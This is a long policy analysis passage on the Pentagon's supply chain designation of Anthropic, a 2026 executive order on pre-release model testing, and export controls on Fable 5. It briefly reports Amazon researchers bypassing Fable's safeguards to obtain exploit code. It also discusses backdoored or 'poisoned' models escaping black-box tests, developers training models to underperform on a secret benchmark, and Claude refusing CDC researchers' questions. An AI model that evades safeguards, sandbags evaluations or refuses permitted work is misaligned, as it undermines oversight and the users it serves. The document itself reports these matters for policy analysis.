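Hegseth had used two laws. Section 3252 of the military code lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives federal agencies a similar power. Challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in that court and one in San Francisco.

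In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. Her evidence included Michael's memorandum, which gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. She also found that the government had denied the company notice and a chance to respond.

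Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that a supplier who openly refuses a contract term is doing neither. The department had also skipped safeguards that Congress and its own rules required. It never told Congress which milder measures it had considered, and its risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although the rules assigned the task to the intelligence under secretary. By then the department no longer claimed that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and argued instead that it might deliver a "poisoned" version in future. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

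The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military procurement during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

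The majority relied on the wording of the 2018 act, which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the judges saw a risk in Claude's training, which could constrain military operations even if Anthropic never altered the model after delivery. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and would have required malicious intent under this statute too.

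According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and a claim that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. Judge Lin's order makes both look weaker. In her account, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. She also found that an unnamed Anthropic executive had "questioned" one use of Claude in operations, but that Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to it. But the D.C. Circuit resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake, and it asked only whether Hegseth's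 judgment was reasonable, a standard that thin evidence could meet.

| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, 2–1 (25 September) |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Failure to give notice first | Violated due process | Harmless error |
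| Position in November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force |

The courts' rulings on the statutes are compatible because the wording differs, but the courts reached contradictory conclusions about motive from the same facts. Anthropic's defeat matters more to contractors than its victory. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government "only had to win once". According to Mondaq, contractors need not remove Claude until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, but the department had already asked some to certify that they were not using it. It had also set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all its dealings with Anthropic's products.

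On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, while the request was pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those reversals show that the full court is willing to overrule such panels, but they don't show how often it declines to do so.

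Neither side was backing down in public. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. The next morning, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Who should limit lawful military use

The Pentagon's first argument is that the president and Congress should decide what the military may do, because voters elect them and can remove them. If the law on surveillance or autonomous weapons is too loose, Congress can tighten it. A supplier that adds its own limits takes part of that decision away from elected officials.

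An officer in combat cannot stop to find out how a company in San Francisco interprets its contract. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of the limits. A model trained on its maker's values might also refuse a lawful order at a critical moment, without anyone at the company intervening. And a limit accepted by the Pentagon would spread to the companies that build its weapons. "Well, who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" Michael asked on CNBC. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank aligned with Trump in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that becomes essential to a mission and keeps control over lawful uses.

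Anthropic bases its case partly on its knowledge of its own product. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee, so "lawful" uses include some that Congress never considered. The company had stated its limits openly, and the Pentagon had worked under them without complaint. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. On this view, Anthropic was declining a sale, as any seller may. In its request for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility.

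These positions allow a buyer to insist on all lawful uses, a seller to refuse, and the buyer to go elsewhere. The Pentagon has a strong case for not buying Claude, and a reasonable one for keeping it out of weapons that contractors build for the military. It has almost no case for ordering those contractors to stop using Claude in unrelated work, and its lawyers did not try to make one. Under the definitions used earlier, that order turned a failed negotiation into an adversarial relationship, because Anthropic stood to lose far more than a single contract.

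The unpredictability of AI supports both sides' arguments. "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," Judge Gregory Katsas said at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. He meant this as a reason to defer to the Pentagon, but it is also a reason to keep the model away from autonomous weapons, as Anthropic wanted.

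### What rival suppliers did

OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that leaked to The Information. His judgment should be discounted somewhat, because he was writing about a competitor on the day it took his customer. If the report is right, OpenAI's deal included some safeguards, but a technical filter differs from the promise Anthropic wanted from the buyer. Hegseth had instructed in January that every new AI contract, with any company, include "any lawful use" wording.

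At the February meeting, Hegseth had used the other suppliers as leverage, telling Anthropic that they had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. But in March, employees of two of those suppliers, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. Several technology trade groups also backed the company, and in California, associations of government contractors warned that their members could face the same treatment without any findings or process.

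A rival developer gains the contracts that Anthropic loses, but a ruling that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier over a contract term also applies to the rival. After seeing a competitor excluded, a developer may accept the government's terms sooner or be more cautious about making the military a large customer.

### Other agencies kept working with Anthropic

Offices in the Commerce Department removed Anthropic's products from their systems in early March, following the president's order. Yet CAISI, which is part of the same department, renegotiated its testing agreement with the company that spring. Anthropic had good reason to keep the agreement, because ending it would have made the Pentagon's description of the company as hostile easier to believe.

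Other parts of the government wanted more of Anthropic's technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a model with strong cyber capabilities, after briefing senior officials at several agencies. It later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together. According to news reports cited in Judge Lin's order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was beginning to use the model. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". According to Freedom Bunker, CNBC reported that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the contract talks collapsed.

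Lin concluded from such dealings that the government did not actually fear sabotage, and she is persuasive on that point. An agency that expected a company to sabotage its own software would not ask it to help protect critical networks. The dealings are more consistent with the theory that won in the D.C. Circuit, because an agency can believe both that Claude is too restricted for a weapon and that it is very useful for finding flaws in software.

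### The right to use and the right to inspect

An "all lawful uses" clause lets a buyer use a model for any legal task, but does not by itself entitle the buyer to see the training data, the developer's own test results or the model's internals. CAISI can test models under its agreements, but a testing agreement does not let an agency use the model for its daily work.

Before any new Claude model goes into operation on Pentagon systems, the department and outside cloud providers run security tests and their own evaluations. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with established baselines and human responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, and only responds to the department's feedback and requests. This account comes from Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, who had an interest in making the checks sound thorough. But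 government lawyers did not dispute it and relied on it in their own arguments. Judge Lin's order describes the method but gives no scores.

The Pentagon can insist on such tests because it decides what runs on its own networks. Any large buyer that hosts a model itself has the same power. The arrangement also reduces configuration drift, because Anthropic cannot alter a Claude Gov model once it is deployed. It has to train a new one and submit it for approval.

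However, these are black-box tests and could miss a backdoor, which is close to what the department said it feared. Lin noted that the department offered no evidence that its tests would miss hidden vulnerabilities. It is still reasonable to worry that they might, but that worry applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The "all lawful uses" clause that the Pentagon demanded would not have protected it from a sabotaged model, because a company planning sabotage could sign the clause as easily as an honest one. To look for a backdoor, the buyer would need to study the training records, fine-tune the model or examine its internals. In the negotiations that Lin describes, the Pentagon asked to use the model more widely but did not ask for deeper inspection.

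The Pentagon's other checks included facility clearances and cloud security certificates, which concern whether a company and its systems can protect sensitive information and reveal little about how a model behaves. The department also audited the Anthropic technology it already had for malicious or accidental intrusions, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing. The two supply chain laws gave Hegseth the power to exclude suppliers but not to inspect them. When his department used the 2018 act, it collected certificates from contractors about whether they used Claude, and learned nothing new about Claude.

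Civilian agencies could get deeper evidence through CAISI's work with GSA on models for USAi, but such evaluations matter only if the buyer acts on them. When GSA suspended Anthropic's models on 27 February, it announced that it "stands with the President". Lin found no documented supply chain concern about Anthropic at any federal agency before that day.

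## The 2026 executive order and its unpublished testing framework

In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump asked AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. He gave the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency. The order came two months after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

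### The terms of the order

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for access. It assigned the work to the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA). The Commerce Department, whose centre already tested frontier models, had only a consultative role.

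The benchmark measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials, but does not need their agreement. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered.

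Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in training is likely to qualify. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the order sets no criteria for the choice. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of such models.

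The government's access is subject to "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but the order leaves the details to the framework. The limits on use matter because the agencies that test these models also want to use them in their work. Three days after signing the order, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The NSA would have an obvious interest in using a powerful hacking model for its own operations during the 30 days, and the order does not settle whether it may.

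Under its final clause, Section 3 cannot be used to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." But the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so the Commerce Department can still use export controls. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked during a review would have to rely on a signed agreement or another law.

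### The draft Trump withdrew

Trump had nearly signed a stricter draft, which would have given the government 90 days to review each model. He withdrew it on 21 May, according to an opinion article in American Courant. Tom's Hardware cites reports that an early version would have made the review mandatory.

Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes months of reported argument between officials who feared AI-assisted cyber attacks and others who thought safety reviews would stifle innovation. It treats the cut in the window from 90 days to 30 as a compromise between them. Companies' objections may also have mattered, since Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* cites press reports that the shorter window was critical to winning over a sceptical industry.

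For a developer that releases a model every six months, 90 days would have been half the time between releases. Even the 30-day window is about four times as long as outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### An imaginary model's path to release

Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to its first outside users on 31 March 2027. In January, while the model is still in training, the developer asks the government whether the model is likely to be covered. Officials run the classified benchmark, and on 12 February the NSA director designates the model as covered. The developer learns the result but perhaps not the threshold, because the order tells officials to share their assessments only "as appropriate".

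Government testers can start on 1 March. On 20 March they discover that the model can break into software that many banks use. They can warn the developer, which may add a safeguard or postpone the release, but the order doesn't let them block it. On 31 March the trusted partners get access, and a bank among them uses the model to find and fix the same flaw in its own systems.

The order sets no timetable after the release to partners. The developer could release the model to every customer on 1 April or limit it to the partners for a year. Just Security points out that press reports of a 30-day review before *public* release do not match the text, which counts the days back from the release to partners. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) adds that it is unclear when the period starts, what would justify extending it and what happens when it ends. The developer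 could also have refused in January, and the order sets no penalty for refusing.

### The August framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The White House would not publish it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official acknowledged the difference, but said that just because something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still described the framework as unpublished.

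Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft before the deadline. Their requests, and what the White House did with them, are not public. On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini's sources also mentioned various smaller companies, but a source in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) said that only a handful of companies were in the room. Nolan reports that those present agreed to the arrangement.

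Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from Axios' *Scoop*, which relies on unnamed people briefed on the meetings. The table compares their account with the text of the order.

| Subject | Text of the order | Framework, according to unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities | Closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined |
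| Open models | No mention | Excluded, with a statement that nothing restricts them once released |
| Reviewers | The NSA director decides on coverage after consulting others | Various officials take part, with no single office in charge |
| Version supplied | No mention | As close to public release as possible |
| Protection | "Appropriate" terms, left to the framework | High-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model |
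| Employees | Terms on insider risk | Limits on their access to the model during the 30 days |

The reported definition is narrower than the order's because it excludes open models, even those that are excellent at hacking. It may also be broader, since "national security risks" could include biological weapons. A developer that knows only these phrases cannot tell whether its next model will qualify.

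Axios did not make clear whose employees would have limited access. Nolan thinks the limit would cover the developer's own staff. If she is right, a company already using the new model to write its software would have to reduce that use for up to a month, on top of any delay to sales. The rule would also address a gap in oversight, because a developer can use a model internally long before anyone outside has tested it.

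The request for near-final versions makes the results more useful. In 2024 the American and British institutes had to test an error-prone version of o1, and they made no claims about other versions. Testing so late also means that testers would find a serious flaw only weeks before release, when the model is hardest to change.

### Which models have gone through the process

There appears to be no public record of the NSA director formally designating a model, or of any model completing the 30-day review. The clearest evidence of how such a review might work is the government's examination of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which took place before the framework existed.

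On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was giving the model only to a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light". OpenAI released the model to everyone the next day, 13 days after the limited launch.

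Accounts of the government's role differ. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which suggests only notification. PYMNTS described the partners as "approved by the administration", which suggests a veto. In either case the review went beyond the order, because OpenAI waited for the administration to agree before moving from trusted partners to the public, a decision the order leaves to the developer.

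The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. It argues that OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department impose export controls on Anthropic's models and concluded that it could face similar treatment if it refused to cooperate. That is plausible, but nobody outside the government knows what officials would have done if OpenAI had refused. OpenAI did delay a major product at the government's request, under a policy that disclaims any power to require a delay.

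According to Forlini, Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. By 19 November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, the newsletter writer Zvi noted in *AI #195*. Both look like the kind of model the framework is meant for, but it is not publicly known whether either went through it.

### The effect on competition

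Developers of smaller and open models told Nolan they feared customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. Some did not know whether they could submit a model. A hospital or bank choosing between two products might well trust the one the NSA had examined, and a developer outside the framework would have no comparable evidence to offer.

But exclusion also helps a company trying to catch up with the leaders, because it can release a model without waiting for a review or giving an intelligence agency a copy. For now, this benefit is more certain than the harm. GPT-5.6 lost 13 days of general sales to its review, while there is no report of the government certifying a model or of a customer changing supplier because of a review. That would change if federal purchasing rules or large companies' insurers began to require proof of review.

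Excluding open models is harder to defend on security grounds. A developer can withdraw or repair a closed model after release but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, so checking an open model before release matters more. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thought the exclusion could give their developers a "boost".

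Including open models would have done little about the Chinese ones, because the framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the American government's "good graces", as one source put it to Axios, and Chinese developers have little reason to care about that. Officials have considered other measures against Chinese models, including trade restrictions and a rule that American companies hosting them must guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches.

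The choice of trusted partners could matter more to competition than the review. Developers used to choose their own early users. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic was expanding access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq. The order gives the government a say in who gets early access. A software company that gets a powerful model months before its competitors can fix its products or build new ones first. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns of a "tiered system" in which some companies get preferential access to the best models.

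Just Security argues that this suits the leading developers, who helped write the rules and can expect good relations with the officials who apply them. OpenAI wanted to go further, and on the day of the order it called for mandatory pre-release tests by the Commerce Department's centre. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI was motivated by both genuine safety concerns and commercial interest, since large companies can afford mandatory reviews more easily than small ones.

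Anthropic publicly called the order "an important step", but the NSA belongs to the department that has labelled the company a supply chain risk. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role in choosing partners could be used against companies "that have any sort of conflict with the administration". The Center for American Progress imagines officials holding back one developer's model while letting a competitor release its own. There is no evidence that officials have used the framework this way, but a company that suspected they had would struggle to prove it while the criteria and results stay secret.

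### Objections and proposed remedies

Critics from across the political spectrum object to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable rules for AI, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

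The administration's answer to the second complaint is the clause ruling out mandatory licensing. On secrecy, it has said it is talking to "many more" companies than the three that commented on the draft, and has no duty to publish all unclassified material. Forlini said it was unclear whether officials kept the framework private for national security, to avoid outside comment or for some other reason.

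There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and escape coverage, and detailed results could show attackers which model to steal. Neither reason justifies hiding the rules on who gets access and how long a review may last. De Mooy points out that export controls have long combined public thresholds, such as encryption key length, with classified methods of assessment. She would publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, along with annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Under her proposal, a model would be cleared automatically when the time ran out unless officials invoked a specific legal power, and a developer could appeal to another part of the government.

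A separate objection is that the same agency sets the standard and applies it. The order mentions the NSA director's decision right after the sentence about the threshold, so that decision could be only the choice of threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as covering both the threshold and the decision on each model. On that reading, nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch an error. The order requires consultation, and Axios reports that the framework involves several officials in the review, but they all work for the same administration.

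The Federation proposes outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure buildings and experience in AI and cybersecurity, and their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. The Federation accepts that the extra step would take time and money. The centres would be less independent of the government than of developers, because the Pentagon would choose them and already pays for much of their work. They could catch a technical mistake in the benchmark more easily than they could resist a politically motivated designation.

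The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A power company could then check whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant could cite the criteria to contest the decision. Publishing them should reveal little of use to an attacker, since they would describe the partners and not the models.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in the House by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would make a larger change by putting the oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership. Trahan told Fortune that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". But civilian control alone would not guarantee openness, since the White House stopped CAISI, a civilian centre, from publishing its assessments in June. A statute that required publication would be harder for the White House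 to override by instruction.

The bill's effect on state laws is the most disputed. It would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan proposed a revision that would override weaker state laws but keep stricter ones. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the revision's chances there.

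### New officials in the autumn

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put it in charge of coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies, according to the announcement quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the group, and its other leaders include Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. The group has no stated enforcement power, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

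The task force's leaders have discussed measures that go beyond the June order. On 12 October Scott Kupor, the vice chair, said that the government should be able to check companies' safety claims itself and would not simply wait for companies to report that the work was done (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). Five days later Clayton said that the group was considering mandatory incident reports (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*). Neither proposal would by itself require a developer to submit a model before release.

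CISA helped to design the framework and advises on designations, but it has no public role in the new group. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, cites experts who think CISA's absence could hamper work with the operators of critical infrastructure, whom the trusted-partner scheme is meant to help. The agency had lost nearly 1,000 employees since January 2025. On 25 November the White House said that it had added more than 200 people and expected to hire at least 400 more, according to MeriTalk.

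On 19 November the administration replaced Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director who had put the order into effect, with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. An unnamed person familiar with the change said Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. The White House was also under criticism for a series of failures at banks, airlines and federal agencies after hurried repairs to flaws that AI had found.

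The order requires the NSA director to consult the National Cyber Director on designations, so Davies now advises on decisions by the NSA, which is part of her former department. Less than a week after her appointment, the White House said it would move its cyber policy teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. As far as is publicly known, these changes did not alter the order or the framework. The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play in overseeing AI.

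## The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from supplying its two newest models to foreign nationals without a licence. By that night the company had switched both models off for all customers worldwide. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the controls as the American government's first explicit limit on the release of a frontier model. Commerce withdrew them 18 days later, after Anthropic strengthened a safeguard and promised officials more help with testing.

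### Before the release

Officials had begun to lose trust in Anthropic before the new models came out. In April the company gave an earlier version of Mythos to 12 partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. About 40 more American software companies then got access. Anthropic next proposed a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more.

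Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. According to the Post, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before the June release.

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable, the public version, had classifiers that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and the company's staff spent thousands of hours in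 total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before the launch.

In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to Anthropic said that the government had approved the release. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source also close to the company made the weaker claim that officials knew of the plan and did not object.

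### The order of 12 June

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company was told on a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

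In the letter, which Bloomberg (2026) obtained, Lutnick required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever they were. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. His stated reason was the risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern obtaining the models.

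### Why a nationality rule shut out everyone

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers these export controls and usually publishes lists of the items that need a licence. It can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

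The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in California who shows controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague in the same office has legally exported them to India. The rule exempts permanent residents and people with certain protected status, such as refugees.

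Anthropic already blocked users in hostile countries by location, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It could not tell a Canadian in Chicago from an American in the same office. Because the order took effect at once and mistakes could be crimes, the company blocked everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) points out that such a rule could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

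It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user only sends a question and gets an answer while the model stays on the company's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under the law, which suggests that members thought the existing law did not cover it.

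The government could reply with two arguments. The first is that access may give away some of the technology, because foreign developers can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The second is that an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might itself count as controlled technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds both arguments strained. BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

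The letter was also broader than one of the rules it was based on, which concerns military intelligence users in a defined set of countries. The letter covered every foreigner, including citizens of allied states. Rozenshtein, writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter, called the legal framework plausible. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI thought the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

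Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation process in the export control statute (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no other department had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

### What Amazon reported

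The most detailed public description of Amazon's findings comes from Anthropic, the company with most reason to play them down. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had the model identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and that in one case it also produced code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had not mentioned the exploit code in its statement of 12 June, which described only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities".

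Amazon was an investor in Anthropic, one of its cloud hosts and a competitor. In a public statement, Amazon described itself as "a leading cloud provider" whose advice governments seek on security risks, and it declined to discuss the details. David Sacks, a White House adviser, described the source of the warning as a "trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government. It is less clear who asked for the tests. Politico quoted a source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had acted on a request or on its own initiative.

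Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the company notified Anthropic promptly. On the Thursday, Jassy mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent. He also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models.

Amazon had a motive to harm a rival. It makes its own models and had agreed to invest in OpenAI. Two weeks after the shutdown, Amazon's Bedrock platform was one of the ways selected customers got OpenAI's new model, according to Quartz (2026).

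But the shutdown also hurt Amazon. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It earned fees from selling Claude, and an Amazon spokesperson confirmed that the cutoff affected the company's cloud business (Miami Herald). Amazon also warned Anthropic first and told the Treasury that all frontier models worried it, including OpenAI's, which a company trying to sabotage a competitor would be unlikely to do. The calls from at least five other companies further reduce the need to explain events by a private Amazon motive. Rivalry may have made Jassy more willing to speak, but there is little evidence that it did.

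Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maker first and give it time to fix the problem. Amazon did tell Anthropic, but Fable had been public for only two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent. Going to the government so soon is easier to defend if the danger was immediate, and Anthropic and the administration disagreed completely about whether it was. Amazon has not claimed that any law required it to report the flaw to officials.

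Kessler gave Congress a different explanation for the order. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. The government has not published the results.

### Recklessness or misunderstanding

Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness." Several sources said the government had told Anthropic that Fable would be the first test case for the new executive order. The administration said officials then asked the company to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it dismissed the request. An official claimed Anthropic had said that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached.

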